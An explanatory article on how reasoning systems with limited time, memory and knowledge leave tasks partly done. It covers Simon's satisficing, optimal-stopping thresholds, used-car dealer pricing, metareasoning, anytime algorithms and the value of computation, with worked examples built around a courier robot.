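# How reasoning systems with limited knowledge and resources carry out tasks only in part

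## Why real reasoning systems cannot finish every task

A reasoning system is a person, a computer program or any other agent that uses what it knows to answer questions and choose what to do. Every such system has finite time, memory and knowledge, so it leaves many tasks partly done. It settles for an approximate answer, gives up a search, or drops one job to attend to another. How it should do this is an old question in economics, psychology, philosophy and artificial intelligence. Much of the modern work goes back to Herbert Simon's writing in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon coined the term "bounded rationality" for his proposal to replace the perfectly rational "economic man" with a chooser who has only the information and computing power that real organisms have.

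### Tasks, knowledge and resources

A task is anything that someone asks a system to do or that the system sets itself. It may be to answer a question, absorb new information or bring about some state of affairs. Some tasks have a natural end, such as picking up an apple, while others have only a direction, such as keeping a delivery company's costs as low as possible. In the online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang calls open-ended goals like this "unreachable".

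Wang uses "knowledge" to mean whatever connects a system's goals to the actions it can take. A courier's knowledge could include a map and a remembered hunch that the post office is quiet at noon. Resources are what a system can use to carry out its tasks, chiefly processing time and memory. For a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, they also include tokens (the fragments of words it reads and writes) and tool calls (its requests to outside programs such as a search engine). In *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, Doyle (1992) adds the patience of the people involved, because a program may have to weigh whether a slow inference would annoy its user more than another question would.

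A system may fail to finish a task because it lacks knowledge or because it lacks resources, and the remedies differ. Suppose a courier robot has 20 errands to run in a town. However long it thinks, it cannot work out from its map and memory whether the pharmacy has closed early today, so it has to phone or go and look. Given enough computation, it can work out the shortest route through all 20 addresses from the map alone. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, gives two more examples of answers that are implied but hard to reach: the millionth digit of π, and perfect play in chess, which the rules determine even though the game is far too large for any computer to search to the end.

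Whether a task can be finished depends on the machine and the deadline. A laptop can find the millionth digit of π in about a second, but a person with a pencil could not do it in an afternoon. The line between lacking knowledge and lacking resources is not always clear. Doyle classifies an agent's ignorance of what its own beliefs imply as missing information, but it looks more like a shortage of resources because more time would fix it. An agent can also use time to gain knowledge, for example by calling the pharmacy.

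### The ideal agent

Theories of rational choice usually start from an agent that never runs short of time or memory. This ideal agent may be uncertain about the facts, but it knows all the consequences of its beliefs and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own preferences. Expected utility is the average of those numbers over the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

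V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here P is the option, the x's are its possible outcomes, the p's are their probabilities and u gives the utility of each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with two gambles. Option A loses €10 with probability ½ and wins €20 with probability ½. Option B loses €10 with probability ⅔ and wins €20 with probability ⅓. If every euro is worth the same to the agent, A is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5 and B is worth ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0, so the ideal agent takes A.

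The formula is less arbitrary than it may look. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent ranks options as the formula does whenever its preferences meet three conditions:

- **Ordering.** The agent can compare any two options, and if it likes P at least as much as Q and Q at least as much as R, it likes P at least as much as R.
- **Continuity.** If Q lies between P and R in the agent's ranking, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q.
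- **Independence.** Mixing the same third option into P and Q, in the same proportion, does not reverse the agent's preference between them.

None of these conditions covers the work of choosing. They require the agent to already have a probability for every contingency and a ranking of every pair of possibilities. Doyle objects that for many realistic problems, most of these probabilities and rankings are unavailable or too numerous to store, and that the time to decide may pass before the agent has calculated which option is best.

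The most demanding assumption is logical omniscience, which means that the agent knows everything its beliefs imply. The usual mathematical model of knowledge builds this in by representing what an agent knows as the set of possible worlds it cannot rule out. Halpern and Pucella explain in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that, because a logical truth holds in every one of those worlds, the agent automatically knows all logical truths and all the consequences of what it knows. Probability theory has the same effect. An agent offered a bet on the millionth digit of π (counting the initial 3) would have to be willing to stake any sum on 5, the right digit, or be irrational.

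Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory, was uneasy about this. In 1967 he observed that a person who complied fully with the theory would have to compute a remote digit of π before betting on it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could include the cost of thinking, and suspected, but could not show, that the attempt would end in paradox.

Logicians have since found several ways to weaken the assumption. Halpern and Pucella compare four, including "algorithmic knowledge", in which an agent knows only what it can work out using some procedure it has. More recently, *Knowledge on a Budget* (2026) treats evidence as requiring resources, and its formulas can state that evidence for a claim is available given a certain resource. These logics describe what a limited reasoner knows, but not how much of its resources it should use to know more.

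### Why no machine meets the ideal

The courier robot's errands show how quickly the ideal becomes impractical for real machines. The robot has 20 choices for the first errand, 19 for the second and so on, which makes 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible orders. A computer that checks a billion orders a second would need about 77 years to check them all, and about 1,600 years if there were one more errand.

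Some methods are faster than checking every order. One of them, dynamic programming, stores the shortest way to cover each subset of the errands and builds up from small subsets to large ones. For 20 errands this takes roughly 20² × 2²⁰, or 420 million, steps, which is under half a second on the same machine. But the number of steps still more than doubles with each added errand, and 60 errands would take over 130,000 years and more memory than any computer has. Specialised route-planning software often does far better than this on ordinary maps, but it is not guaranteed to do so on every map.

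Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that resource limits matter to philosophy as well as engineering, because the study of how much time, memory and randomness a problem needs bears directly on what we can mean by knowing something, including logical omniscience. Even checking one's own beliefs for consistency, which seems like a minimal requirement of rationality, can take too long to finish. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered an agent with 140 logically independent beliefs. These have 2¹⁴⁰ combinations of true and false, or about 1.4 × 10⁴², and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, an ultra-fast supercomputer would take 20 billion years to check them all. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more beliefs in the same time.

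New tasks also arrive while old ones are running. In a summary of *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang describes real systems as finite, open to new information and working in real time. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that, in real time, several tasks may come up at once and one may interrupt another. The robot may get an urgent request to collect a prescription when it is halfway through planning its route. Icard describes a mail-sorting machine that reads handwritten postcodes and jams if the next parcel arrives before it has dealt with the last one, so a slower, more accurate reading can be the wrong choice. Similarly, if news comes in faster than a system can absorb it, the system acts on beliefs that are already out of date, which Doyle calls mental inertia.

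All these tasks use the same time and memory, so a system may be better off abandoning even a task it could finish. In Doyle's example, a reasoner that immediately answers "I don't know" to a hopeless question may save enough time to answer several others.

Many tasks do finish, as when a calculator adds two numbers exactly and stops. In the chapter of *A General Theory of Intelligence* on intelligence under restriction, Wang explains that conventional software has finite resources, but they are sufficient for its goals, and it attempts nothing else. When a disk is full, the user, not the computer, decides what to delete. Unfinished tasks become a problem for a system that must handle any task it is given and has nobody to pass the hard ones to.

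### Whether the ideal should remain the standard

One response is to keep the ideal agent as the standard and treat limited time and memory as an excuse for falling short of it. A chess player who misses a forced win has a good excuse, but the winning move was still the one to play. Icard remarks that the move follows from what the player knows, and it would obviously have served the player's aim. Defenders of this view often compare the ideal agent to the frictionless surfaces of introductory physics. They begin with the simple case and then judge real agents by how close they come to it.

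Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter take a similar view of machines. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they consider any mention of resource limits in the definition superfluous or wrong. They argue that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Their ideal is AIXI, a theoretical learning agent with unlimited computing resources. Wang replies that a system with limited resources does not necessarily become more like an unlimited one as its resources grow, so closeness to AIXI is a poor measure of such a system.

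The simplest objection to the ideal is that a standard no agent can follow gives no guidance. Thorstad, in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, compares mental limits to physical ones. Nobody has a duty to lift a five-ton boulder, because nobody can, and it may be irrational to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train, even for someone who could manage the walk. Thorstad thinks mental limits matter in the same way, whether they make a task impossible or mean it would take a great deal of time or effort.

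Jennifer Carr responds to this in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022), which is mainly about belief, though she notes that some of the argument extends to action. She points out that people with the delusion that one of their limbs belongs to someone else cannot, in some sense, believe otherwise, but their belief is still irrational. On guidance, she compares the rules of reason to those of a library. Borrowers must return books on time, pay a fine if they are late, and take the collection agency's calls if they haven't paid. Someone with an overdue book can no longer be an ideal borrower, but the library still has instructions for that person. On Carr's account, "ought" always picks out the best of the open possibilities. For the ideal "ought", which possibilities are open doesn't depend on the agent's mental limits, while everyday advice holds some of those limits fixed.

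The ideal and the advice can therefore belong to one system of rules, but this does not show that anyone can derive the advice from the ideal. Carr says that the ideal rules determine only what ranks highest. Trying to get as close as possible to the ideal is not a safe policy either. Daoust (2024), in *What second-best epistemology could be*, applies the theory of the second best to belief: when circumstances are not ideal, approximating the ideal can be worse than doing something else. For example, after an hour of exhaustive checking, the errand robot has compared 3.6 trillion orders, which is closer to what the ideal agent does than a quick look at the map would be. But it has covered less than two millionths of the possibilities and lost an hour of the shops' opening time.

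Carr's other argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that any standard below the ideal has to specify which limits count, and she doubts there is a principled way to do so. A small memory seems to justify a lower standard in a way that a habit of overconfidence does not. Thorstad proposes taking an agent's cognitive architecture as given, meaning the features that stay constant over time and across kinds of problem, and holding the agent responsible for the strategies it runs on that architecture. Thorstad admits that this may not separate the two perfectly. It seems good enough for the courier robot, whose processor and memory are fixed on the day but whose search method can change.

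The dispute is less sharp if one separates a standard for judging results from advice on how to get them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does. Peano's axioms define correct arithmetic, but they are not a way to teach a child to add. In the same way, the shortest route remains the right standard for judging the robot's finished plan, and a plan 3% longer than that falls equally short whoever made it. But the robot cannot get a rule for when to stop looking from the ideal agent, because the ideal agent's thinking takes no time and uses no resources. Researchers have offered three main answers to how far a system should take a task. Simon's is to stop as soon as an option meets a set standard, which he called an aspiration level. Work on metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations to carry out, recommends stopping when the expected improvement from the next computation no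 longer justifies the time and resources it would use. In Wang's own design, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), tasks have no finishing point. The system divides its time and memory among competing tasks and works on each as far as its share allows.

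## Stopping when the result is good enough

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes a searcher that looks at options one after another and takes the first that meets its aspiration level. Simon named this procedure satisficing a year later.

### Simon's model

Simon's agent can rate each outcome as either satisfactory (1) or unsatisfactory (0), without assigning it an exact utility. His example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and anything less as unsatisfactory. This threshold is the seller's aspiration level, a term Simon borrowed from psychology.

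On this scale, offers of $16,000 and $25,000 have the same value, even though any seller would prefer the larger one. Simon's main defense of the scale is that the seller may never have to choose between them, because offers often come one at a time and he may have to accept or refuse each one before he sees the next. Simon adds that if extra money matters less and less to the seller as the price rises, two values may be a fair approximation to what he wants.

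The two-valued scale also shortens the search. A chess player who wants the best move has to compare every move, but one who wants a good move can look for a line that leads to a clearly won position, check the opponent's replies, and drop the line if any reply prevents that position. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. There were about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next eight moves on each side, and he needed to examine fewer than 100.

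Some choices involve several things that are hard to weigh against each other. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate and prestige without knowing how much of one they would give up for more of another. In Simon's account, the chooser can set a minimum acceptable level for each and accept a job that meets them all.

If the level were fixed, the search could go on for ever or end at the first option. Simon therefore lets the level rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. He calls this "a vague principle", but it means that if nothing passes, the level drops until something does. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, apply it to the house sale. A string of bids just short of the seller's price may lead him to raise it, while a string of low bids may lead him to lower it. An agent can also keep its level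 and search more widely for options. The more an agent relies on this, the more persistent Simon calls it.

### Whether this is optimising with the costs counted

An economist can reply that the seller is still optimising. Finding buyers takes time and money, so a seller who counts those costs will also take the first offer above some threshold. On this view, the aspiration level is the price at which looking for another offer is no longer worth the cost.

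The calculation is short. Suppose that offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that each one costs the seller 0.02 to obtain. A seller considering an offer of t gains from the next offer, x, only if x is higher than t. The expected gain is

∫ₜ¹ (x − t) dx = (1 − t)² / 2

The seller should stop when this is no more than 0.02, so the best threshold is

t = 1 − √(2 × 0.02) = 0.8

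One offer in five is above 0.8, so the seller sees five offers on average before accepting one. The accepted offer averages 0.9, and five offers cost 0.1, which leaves 0.8. The threshold therefore equals what the seller can expect to make by carrying on. With a threshold of 0.5, the seller needs two offers on average and nets 0.71, while with a threshold of 0.95 the seller needs twenty and nets 0.575.

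Simon had worked out a version of this in the appendix to the 1955 paper. The seller sets a new acceptance price each day and is sure to sell on the final day if he has not sold before then. The best price on any day equals what he expects to get if he does not sell that day and chooses well afterwards, so he can find the prices by working backwards from the final day. If one offer between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, arrives each day for four days, he should hold out for about 0.70 on the first day, 0.63 on the second and 0.5 on the third, and accept any offer on the fourth. So even a seller who knows the odds perfectly may lower his price as time runs out.

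*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than 60 years of research, reports that later work on search often arrived at thresholds too. One well-known case is the secretary problem, in which an employer sees candidates in random order, can only rank each one against those already seen, and cannot call anyone back. To have the best chance of hiring the top candidate, the employer should turn down the first 37% and then take the first person who is better than all of them.

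The objection is therefore right about the form of the rule, but on Simon's account it assumes the seller knows too much. To calculate the best acceptance price, the seller needs "virtually complete information" about the offers he might receive on every later day. Simon grants that if an agent could measure both its payoffs and its search costs, one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence. But agents generally don't know these costs, and he thinks this is why simpler models are useful.

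Simon suggests a "more bumbling kind of rationality" for a seller without this information. The seller starts with a high price, watches the offers, and adjusts the price until he accepts an offer, without calculating any probabilities.

An example shows what this can gain and lose. Suppose the seller believes that offers for the house are spread evenly between $10,000 and $20,000, and each costs him $200 to obtain. These are the earlier figures rescaled, so the best threshold is $18,000. A second seller also starts at $18,000 but lowers his threshold by $1,000 each time he refuses an offer. The table gives the average each seller would make after search costs, both if the belief is right and if the highest offer is really $17,000.

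| Seller | Offers up to $20,000 | Offers up to $17,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Holds out for $18,000 | $18,000 | Never sells |
| Starts at $18,000, cuts $1,000 after each refusal | $17,430 | $14,490 |
| Knows the true range and uses the best threshold | $18,000 | $15,330 |

The seller who cuts his price gives up $570 when the belief is right, but he still sells when it is wrong. In that case, the seller with the "optimal" threshold keeps paying for offers he will always refuse.

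A defender of optimising can object that the first seller should have assigned probabilities to different possible markets and revised them as offers came in. That would have helped if he had thought of the weak market in advance and given it a sensible probability. It is also a much longer calculation, and he would have to count the resources spent on thinking as well as on finding buyers. The objection holds for a system that knows the probabilities and the resources required. If the system knows neither, an observer with better information may be able to show that its threshold was the best one, but the system could not have chosen it for that reason.

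### Known and unknown odds

Artinger and colleagues organise their survey around this difference. They use "risk" for situations in which the agent knows all the options, all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in a lottery, and "uncertainty" for situations in which nobody could list all the outcomes in advance. They also class problems that are fully specified but too large to compute, such as chess, as uncertainty, because the agent cannot calculate the best option there either.

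They conclude that satisficing is usually a mistake when the agent knows the odds and all the options are available. A house seller with bids of $16,000 and $25,000 should take the larger one. If the agent knows the odds but has to search for options, a well-chosen aspiration level can be the best rule. Under uncertainty there is no best rule to compare satisficing with, so they recommend testing rules against each other on cases that were not used to design them.

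Simple rules can do well in such tests even when thinking costs nothing. The survey explains this by splitting the error of a prediction into parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's predictions are off on average. Variance is how much they change from one sample of data to another, and noise is error that no method can remove. A complicated method can have little bias but a lot of variance, because it must estimate many quantities from the same limited data. A crude rule has lower variance because it estimates few quantities or none, and when data are scarce, this can more than make up for its bias.

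The survey cites a study in which DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared the standard method of choosing an optimal portfolio with splitting the money equally. The standard method would need about 250 years of stock data to outperform equal splitting with 25 assets, and about 500 years with 50. The survey notes that equal splitting involves no search and no aspiration level. The result is therefore evidence for simple rules rather than for satisficing.

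The survey also counts as satisficing some rules that differ greatly from that of Simon's house seller, who ends the search at the first acceptable option. One of these rules uses a cut-off date to classify customers, predicting that they will buy again if their last purchase was recent enough. Across 60 datasets, it was the best single predictor of future events such as purchases, ahead of much more complex machine-learning methods. But in a study of 63 datasets by Şimşek and Buckmann, the advantage of simple rules disappeared as the samples grew.

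Other studies in the survey come closer to Simon's model. Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe tracked shoppers' eyes as they chose between familiar brands of instant noodles. A model with a separate standard for each attribute predicted their behaviour much better than one that added the attributes up into a single utility. When the shoppers found a packet that met all their standards, they spent some time checking further information before stopping.

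An earlier study by the same team as the survey examined when taxi drivers end their shifts. It compared two utility-maximising models with four satisficing rules. For the vast majority of drivers, the best predictor was a rule of stopping after a fixed number of hours or a fixed amount of income. Earlier researchers had suspected that drivers with an income target go home too early on good days, but hourly earnings were barely predictable, which makes it hard for drivers to plan around such days. The drivers' targets stayed the same from day to day, so the study supports Simon's stopping rule but not his account of how aspiration levels change.

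### How car dealers set prices

Like Simon's house seller, used-car dealers don't know what the next customer will pay, and few cars are similar enough for a close comparison. In *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025) followed the prices of two BMW models on a large German website for 15 months from December 2010. They treated cars as matching if they were the same on 27 advertised attributes. They analysed 16,356 cars from 628 dealers and also interviewed 55 dealers.

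The typical dealer opened a little below the middle of the price range for matching cars. Of the dealers who changed their prices, the average one waited 33 days and then took off 3.4%, or a little over €800 on an average BMW 320. Some 97% of all price changes were cuts. The researchers sorted the dealers into three main groups:

| Pricing pattern | Share of dealers | Share of cars |
|---|---|---|
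| Cuts the price at regular intervals, on average after 24 days | 51% | 64% |
| Cuts the price at shrinking intervals (47 days, then 40, then 37) | 27% | 31% |
| Never changes the price | 19% | 3% |

The remaining 3% of dealers fitted no pattern. Artinger and Gigerenzer conclude that 97% of dealers use an aspiration level, but this includes those who never change their prices. Those dealers have a standard but don't adjust it as Simon described. Only 78% of dealers adjusted their standard that way, though they sold 95% of the cars.

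Falling prices alone would not show that the dealers were satisficing, because a fully informed seller with a deadline would lower the price too. A better clue is what the researchers call the cheap twin paradox. For 14% of the cars, the same dealer was offering a matching car at a different price on the same day. We would expect this if each car's price depends on how long that car has been on the lot. A dealer who worked out the best price each day would have less reason to price matching cars differently, since a buyer can't judge how a car drives from its time on the lot. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a dealer might also use two prices to sell to two kinds of customer.

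The interviews support this, with 88% of the dealers saying they reconsider the price after a fixed interval. But the rule was not entirely mechanical, because 70% looked at online listings or market surveys before deciding how much to take off. The other 30% had settled the amount when they set the opening price.

Dealers also seem to adapt the rule to their local market. They waited about 3% less before changing a price for each additional competitor in the region, which makes sense if more competition lets them learn faster that a price is too high. But the local and dealership characteristics together explained less than 8% of the variation in waiting times across dealers.

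Artinger and Gigerenzer estimate that the dealers' pricing earned an average profit of 18%, compared with 7% if they had drawn prices at random from a range, as a standard economic model of such markets recommends. This is weaker support for satisficing than it appears, because they inferred sale prices from the last advertised price and had to estimate the most that customers would pay. More importantly, software that recalculates prices as demand changes would be a harder test than random pricing, and they leave that comparison to future research.

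### Where the level comes from

The house seller's aspiration level of $15,000 is given without explaining how to choose it. A footnote in Simon's 1953 draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* leaves the question of how to set aspiration levels rationally to a later paper. The appendix to the 1955 version answers it for a seller who knows how likely different offers are, and advises other sellers to start "quite high". Almost seventy years later, Artinger and colleagues found few models of satisficing under uncertainty that specify how aspiration levels form and change.

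The starting level can matter a great deal. Suppose offers for the house go up to $25,000, and the seller holds out for $18,000 as before. He sells after about two offers and makes $21,070 on average, when the best threshold would have made him $22,550. His search went well, so he has no reason to suspect a mistake. Starting too high wastes some time, but the seller can learn from the offers he refuses.

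People often take their first level from what they can see around them. The car dealers could look up what others were asking for matching cars. Firms tend to use their own past results, though a study of news magazines by Blettner and colleagues found that the magazines looked more at their competitors when they were close to bankruptcy. The employer in the secretary problem gets a standard from the candidates already turned down. All of these methods need comparable cases, and a system facing a new kind of task may have none. The courier robot from the previous section could accept any route under 12 kilometres, but in an unfamiliar town it would not know whether that was easy or impossible.

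### More than one task

Simon's model also gives little guidance on how to divide effort between tasks. Suppose the robot has half an hour to plan its route, find out when the pharmacy closes and trace a parcel with a smudged address. It can set a standard for each job and stop once the result meets it. But if the best route it has found after 20 minutes is 13 kilometres long and still misses the standard, the stopping rule does not determine whether the robot should keep looking, accept that route or start on the parcel.

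Simon's method for choosing between jobs, which sets a separate minimum for salary, climate and so on, doesn't help much here. An option is satisfactory only if it meets every minimum, so finishing two of the robot's three tasks in the half-hour would count the same as finishing none. The economist Reinhard Selten later developed a procedure in which the agent ranks its aspirations and adjusts them one by one as the search goes on. The robot could use this ranking to decide which standards to relax first, but it would still need a way to decide how many minutes to give each task.

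Letting the levels change could even make the problem worse. If the robot finds short routes easily, its standard for routes goes up and it spends longer on them. If it makes no progress with the parcel, its standard for that task goes down and it soon gives up. The robot would then spend more time on the easier task, even if the parcel contained someone's medicine.

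## Stopping when more thinking costs more than it gains

Metareasoning treats thinking as an action with benefits and drawbacks. When the courier robot has to decide whether to spend its next minute thinking about the route or the smudged parcel, it starts by estimating what that minute would achieve.

### Thinking as an action with a price

The statistician I. J. Good called this idea Type II rationality. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, explain that Good used Type I for the rationality of an ideal agent and Type II for rationality that also takes into account the time and effort of deliberation. Under Type II, Savage's bettor can leave the remote digit of π uncomputed when computing it would take too much work.

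In 1968, Good proposed that a chess program should choose which lines of play to analyse by how much the analysis was likely to improve its move, according to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014). Decision theorists already valued information, such as a surveyor's report for a buyer, by how much it improves the resulting decision on average. A computation can be valued in the same way, even though its result follows from what the agent already knows.

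AI researchers developed the idea in the 1980s. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, objected that computer scientists usually treated anything short of a full answer as worthless, even though many methods produce useful partial answers. Horvitz therefore split the value of running a program into two parts. One is the value of knowing more about the problem, such as a patient's likely diagnosis. The other is the loss from the reasoning itself, which includes delay and may include a doctor's difficulty in following the program's explanation.

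In Horvitz's main example, a computer in an intensive-care unit has to decide whether to give a costly treatment to a patient with worsening breathing, based on the probability that the patient has a certain condition. The computer estimates this probability by repeated random simulation. The longer it runs, the more precise the estimate becomes and the less likely a wrong decision is. Meanwhile, Horvitz writes, "our patient has been gasping for breath". A doctor has told the system in advance how quickly delay reduces the value of an answer. Multiplying the value of the estimate by this discount gives a curve that rises over time, peaks and then falls. The computer should act at the peak, even though more simulation would still improve its estimate.

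### Answers that improve with time

Stopping early is only useful if the method already has an answer to give. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, named such methods anytime algorithms. They give an answer whenever they are interrupted, and the answer tends to be better the longer they have run. Dean and Boddy's example is a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. Someone hidden behind a partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, so the robot sometimes has plenty of time to classify an object and sometimes very little. A method that takes five seconds to produce any answer is useless when the robot has three seconds, and its answer is no better with ten seconds than with five.

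Boddy and Dean later studied a robot courier that plans its deliveries with an anytime algorithm. The robot starts with a complete tour and keeps looking for changes that shorten it, so it always has a tour to follow. They ran the algorithm many times to measure its performance profile, a curve that gives the expected quality of the answer for each running time.

With a performance profile and a price for time, finding the best moment to stop is a short calculation. Say that the expected quality of the robot's route after t seconds is

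q(t) = 1 − e^(−t/10)

where 0 is the value of an unplanned route and 1 that of the best one. Quality reaches 0.63 after 10 seconds and 0.86 after 20, so each second adds less than the one before. If each second costs 0.02 on the same scale, the net value is

1 − e^(−t/10) − 0.02t

This is highest when the next instant of planning adds exactly what it costs:

0.1 × e^(−t/10) = 0.02, so t = 10 ln 5 ≈ 16 seconds

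At that point the route has a quality of 0.8. Subtracting 0.32 for the time spent planning leaves a net value of 0.48. If the robot kept planning until the quality reached 0.99, it would need 46 seconds and the net value would fall to 0.07.

Doubling the cost to 0.04 a second lowers the best stopping time to 10 ln 2.5, or about 9 seconds, with a quality of 0.6. Each doubling shortens the time by about 7 seconds, until the cost reaches 0.1 a second and planning is no longer worth starting.

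The robot's stopping level, like that of the house seller who knew the odds, comes from a calculation and changes with the costs, which for the robot are the resources used in thinking.

The urgency of a task also affects which method is best. Horvitz compares the random simulation with a rougher method that leaves out the less important parts of the medical model. The rough method improves faster at first but does worse in the long run. If the patient's oxygen level becomes critical, the rough method is better. If blood pressure suddenly collapses, applying a stored rule with almost no computation may be best. Horvitz sketches these cases as curves without numbers, but the robot example can illustrate them with numbers. Suppose the robot has a quick planner whose quality is 0.6 × (1 − e^(−t/3)) and a stored route worth 0.25 that takes no time to look up. The table gives the net value of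 each option, with the best stopping time in brackets.

| Cost per second | Slow planner | Quick planner | Stored route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.48 (16 s) | 0.40 (7 s) | 0.25 |
| 0.04 | 0.23 (9 s) | 0.29 (5 s) | 0.25 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 (2 s) | 0.14 (3 s) | 0.25 |

### The value of one more computation

A performance profile describes a whole run of a procedure. It can't help a chess program decide which of a thousand positions to look at next. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, dealt with this by treating each step of a search as a decision of its own. In a slightly simplified form, the value they give to a computation S is

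V(S) = E[U(β) − U(α)] − C(|S|)

- α is the action the agent would take if it stopped thinking now.
- β is the action it would choose after carrying out S, which may be the same as α.
- U is the utility of an action, leaving aside any delay.
- E means the average over the possible results of S, which the agent doesn't know in advance.
- |S| is the time S takes, and C(|S|) is the cost of waiting that long.

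The agent carries out the computation with the highest value, recalculates the values, and repeats this until no computation has a positive value. Then it takes whichever action looks best.

Under the formula, learning something has no value if it leaves the decision unchanged. Suppose the robot is about to take the coast road, which it values at 0.6. It thinks the hill road is equally likely to be worth 0.4 or 0.7, and a calculation would show which, at a loss of 0.02. Half the time the result would make the robot switch roads and gain 0.1, so the calculation is worth 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. If the hill road could be worth at most 0.58, the calculation could not change the decision, so it would be worth −0.02 however uncertain the robot was about the road.

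S may be only the first of many computations, so its full value depends on what the agent would compute afterward. Because there are usually far too many possible sequences to consider, Russell and Wefald value each computation as if it were the last before the agent acts. This one-step approximation makes the formula usable, but they also showed that it is "untenable in general".

The one-step rule fails when one computation can't change the decision but two could. Suppose the coast road is now worth 0.7 and the hill road has two stretches, each equally likely to add 0.4 or 0.1 to the hill road's value. Simulating the traffic on one stretch costs 0.01. If the first stretch turns out well, the robot's estimate for the hill road rises to 0.65, still too low for it to switch. Under the one-step rule, the first simulation therefore has no benefit, and the robot stops. But the robot could simulate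 the first stretch and go on to the second only if the first is good. There is a 1 in 4 chance that both are good, which would make the hill road worth 0.8, a gain of 0.1 over the coast road. The expected gain is 0.025 and the expected cost is 0.015, so the robot should run the first simulation.

The one-step rule errs only by stopping too early. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the rule recommends another computation, the best possible policy does too. They also prove that stopping is right if the rule would stop now and in every situation that further computing could lead to. The planning curve in the earlier example is an easy case because each second adds less than the last. *Learning to select computations* (2017) notes that the one-step rule is optimal when returns diminish like this, and deliberates too little when they don't.

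Hay and colleagues show that an agent following the best policy can spend more on a decision than the decision is worth, although it doesn't do so on average. In their example, one action succeeds half the time. Another has a success rate of either one third or two thirds, with equal probability, and the agent can spend resources to simulate it. After one success and one failure, the evidence cancels out and the agent is as uncertain as when it began. If simulating was worthwhile at the start, it still is, because the agent can't recover what it has already spent. Each further pair of simulations has a 4 in 9 chance of cancelling out again, so an unlucky agent can end up spending more than even a certain answer would have been worth.

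### Search in games

Russell and Wefald tested the one-step rule on Othello, a board game in which players capture their opponent's pieces by trapping them between their own. The standard method, alpha-beta search, looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips any line of play that can't affect the choice of move. Their program instead examined positions in order of estimated value and stopped when no position was worth the time needed to examine it. Both programs used the same formula to score positions, but theirs soundly beat alpha-beta search while examining far fewer of them.

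Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, improved the program by letting it evaluate the possible replies to a move one at a time. He adjusted how heavily the program weighed the time it used until it played at least as well as its opponent, then compared how many positions each had examined.

| Opponent | Games won by Russell's program | Games won by alpha-beta | Positions examined by Russell's program | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
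|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, 2 moves ahead | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| Alpha-beta, 6 moves ahead | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

The deeper opponent examined about 60 times as many positions and still lost most of the games. Eight games are too few to show which program was stronger, since a player no better than its opponent would win at least six of them about 14% of the time. The difference in positions is much too large to be luck. But this count leaves out the time the winning program spends choosing which position to examine, and Russell admits that the formula for this is "not that easy to evaluate on the fly". The results show that the winning program chose its positions well, but not that it would win if both programs had the same amount of time.

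Go programs later used a different rule for choosing what to simulate. It came from the mathematics of slot machines, where a gambler has to find the best machine while losing money on the bad ones. Hay and colleagues argue that this is the wrong model for thinking, because simulating a terrible move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. The rule therefore makes the program less likely to simulate moves that look poor but deserve another look. It also has no stopping point, since the gambler is supposed to play forever. Hay and colleagues instead built rules on the value of computation, and these did better than the slot-machine rule both in simple one-off choices and in Go.

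### Dividing time among several tasks

The same reasoning applies to dividing a fixed amount of time between tasks. Dean and Boddy's rule is to cut the time into small slices and give each slice to the procedure whose answer would gain the most value from it. If every procedure has diminishing returns, small enough slices bring the division as close to the best one as desired.

Suppose the courier robot has half an hour for its two remaining jobs. Spending t minutes planning the route is worth 1 − e^(−t/10). Tracing the parcel is slower, but the parcel contains medicine and matters three times as much, so spending t minutes on it is worth 3 × (1 − e^(−t/20)). At the start, tracing the parcel adds value at a rate of 0.15 per minute and planning the route adds 0.1, so the robot begins with the parcel. After about 8 minutes the two rates are equal, and from then on the robot divides its time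 between the jobs to keep the rates equal.

| Division of 30 minutes | Value of route | Value of parcel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes each | 0.78 | 1.58 | 2.36 |
| All on the parcel | 0 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 7.3 on the route, 22.7 on the parcel | 0.52 | 2.04 | 2.55 |

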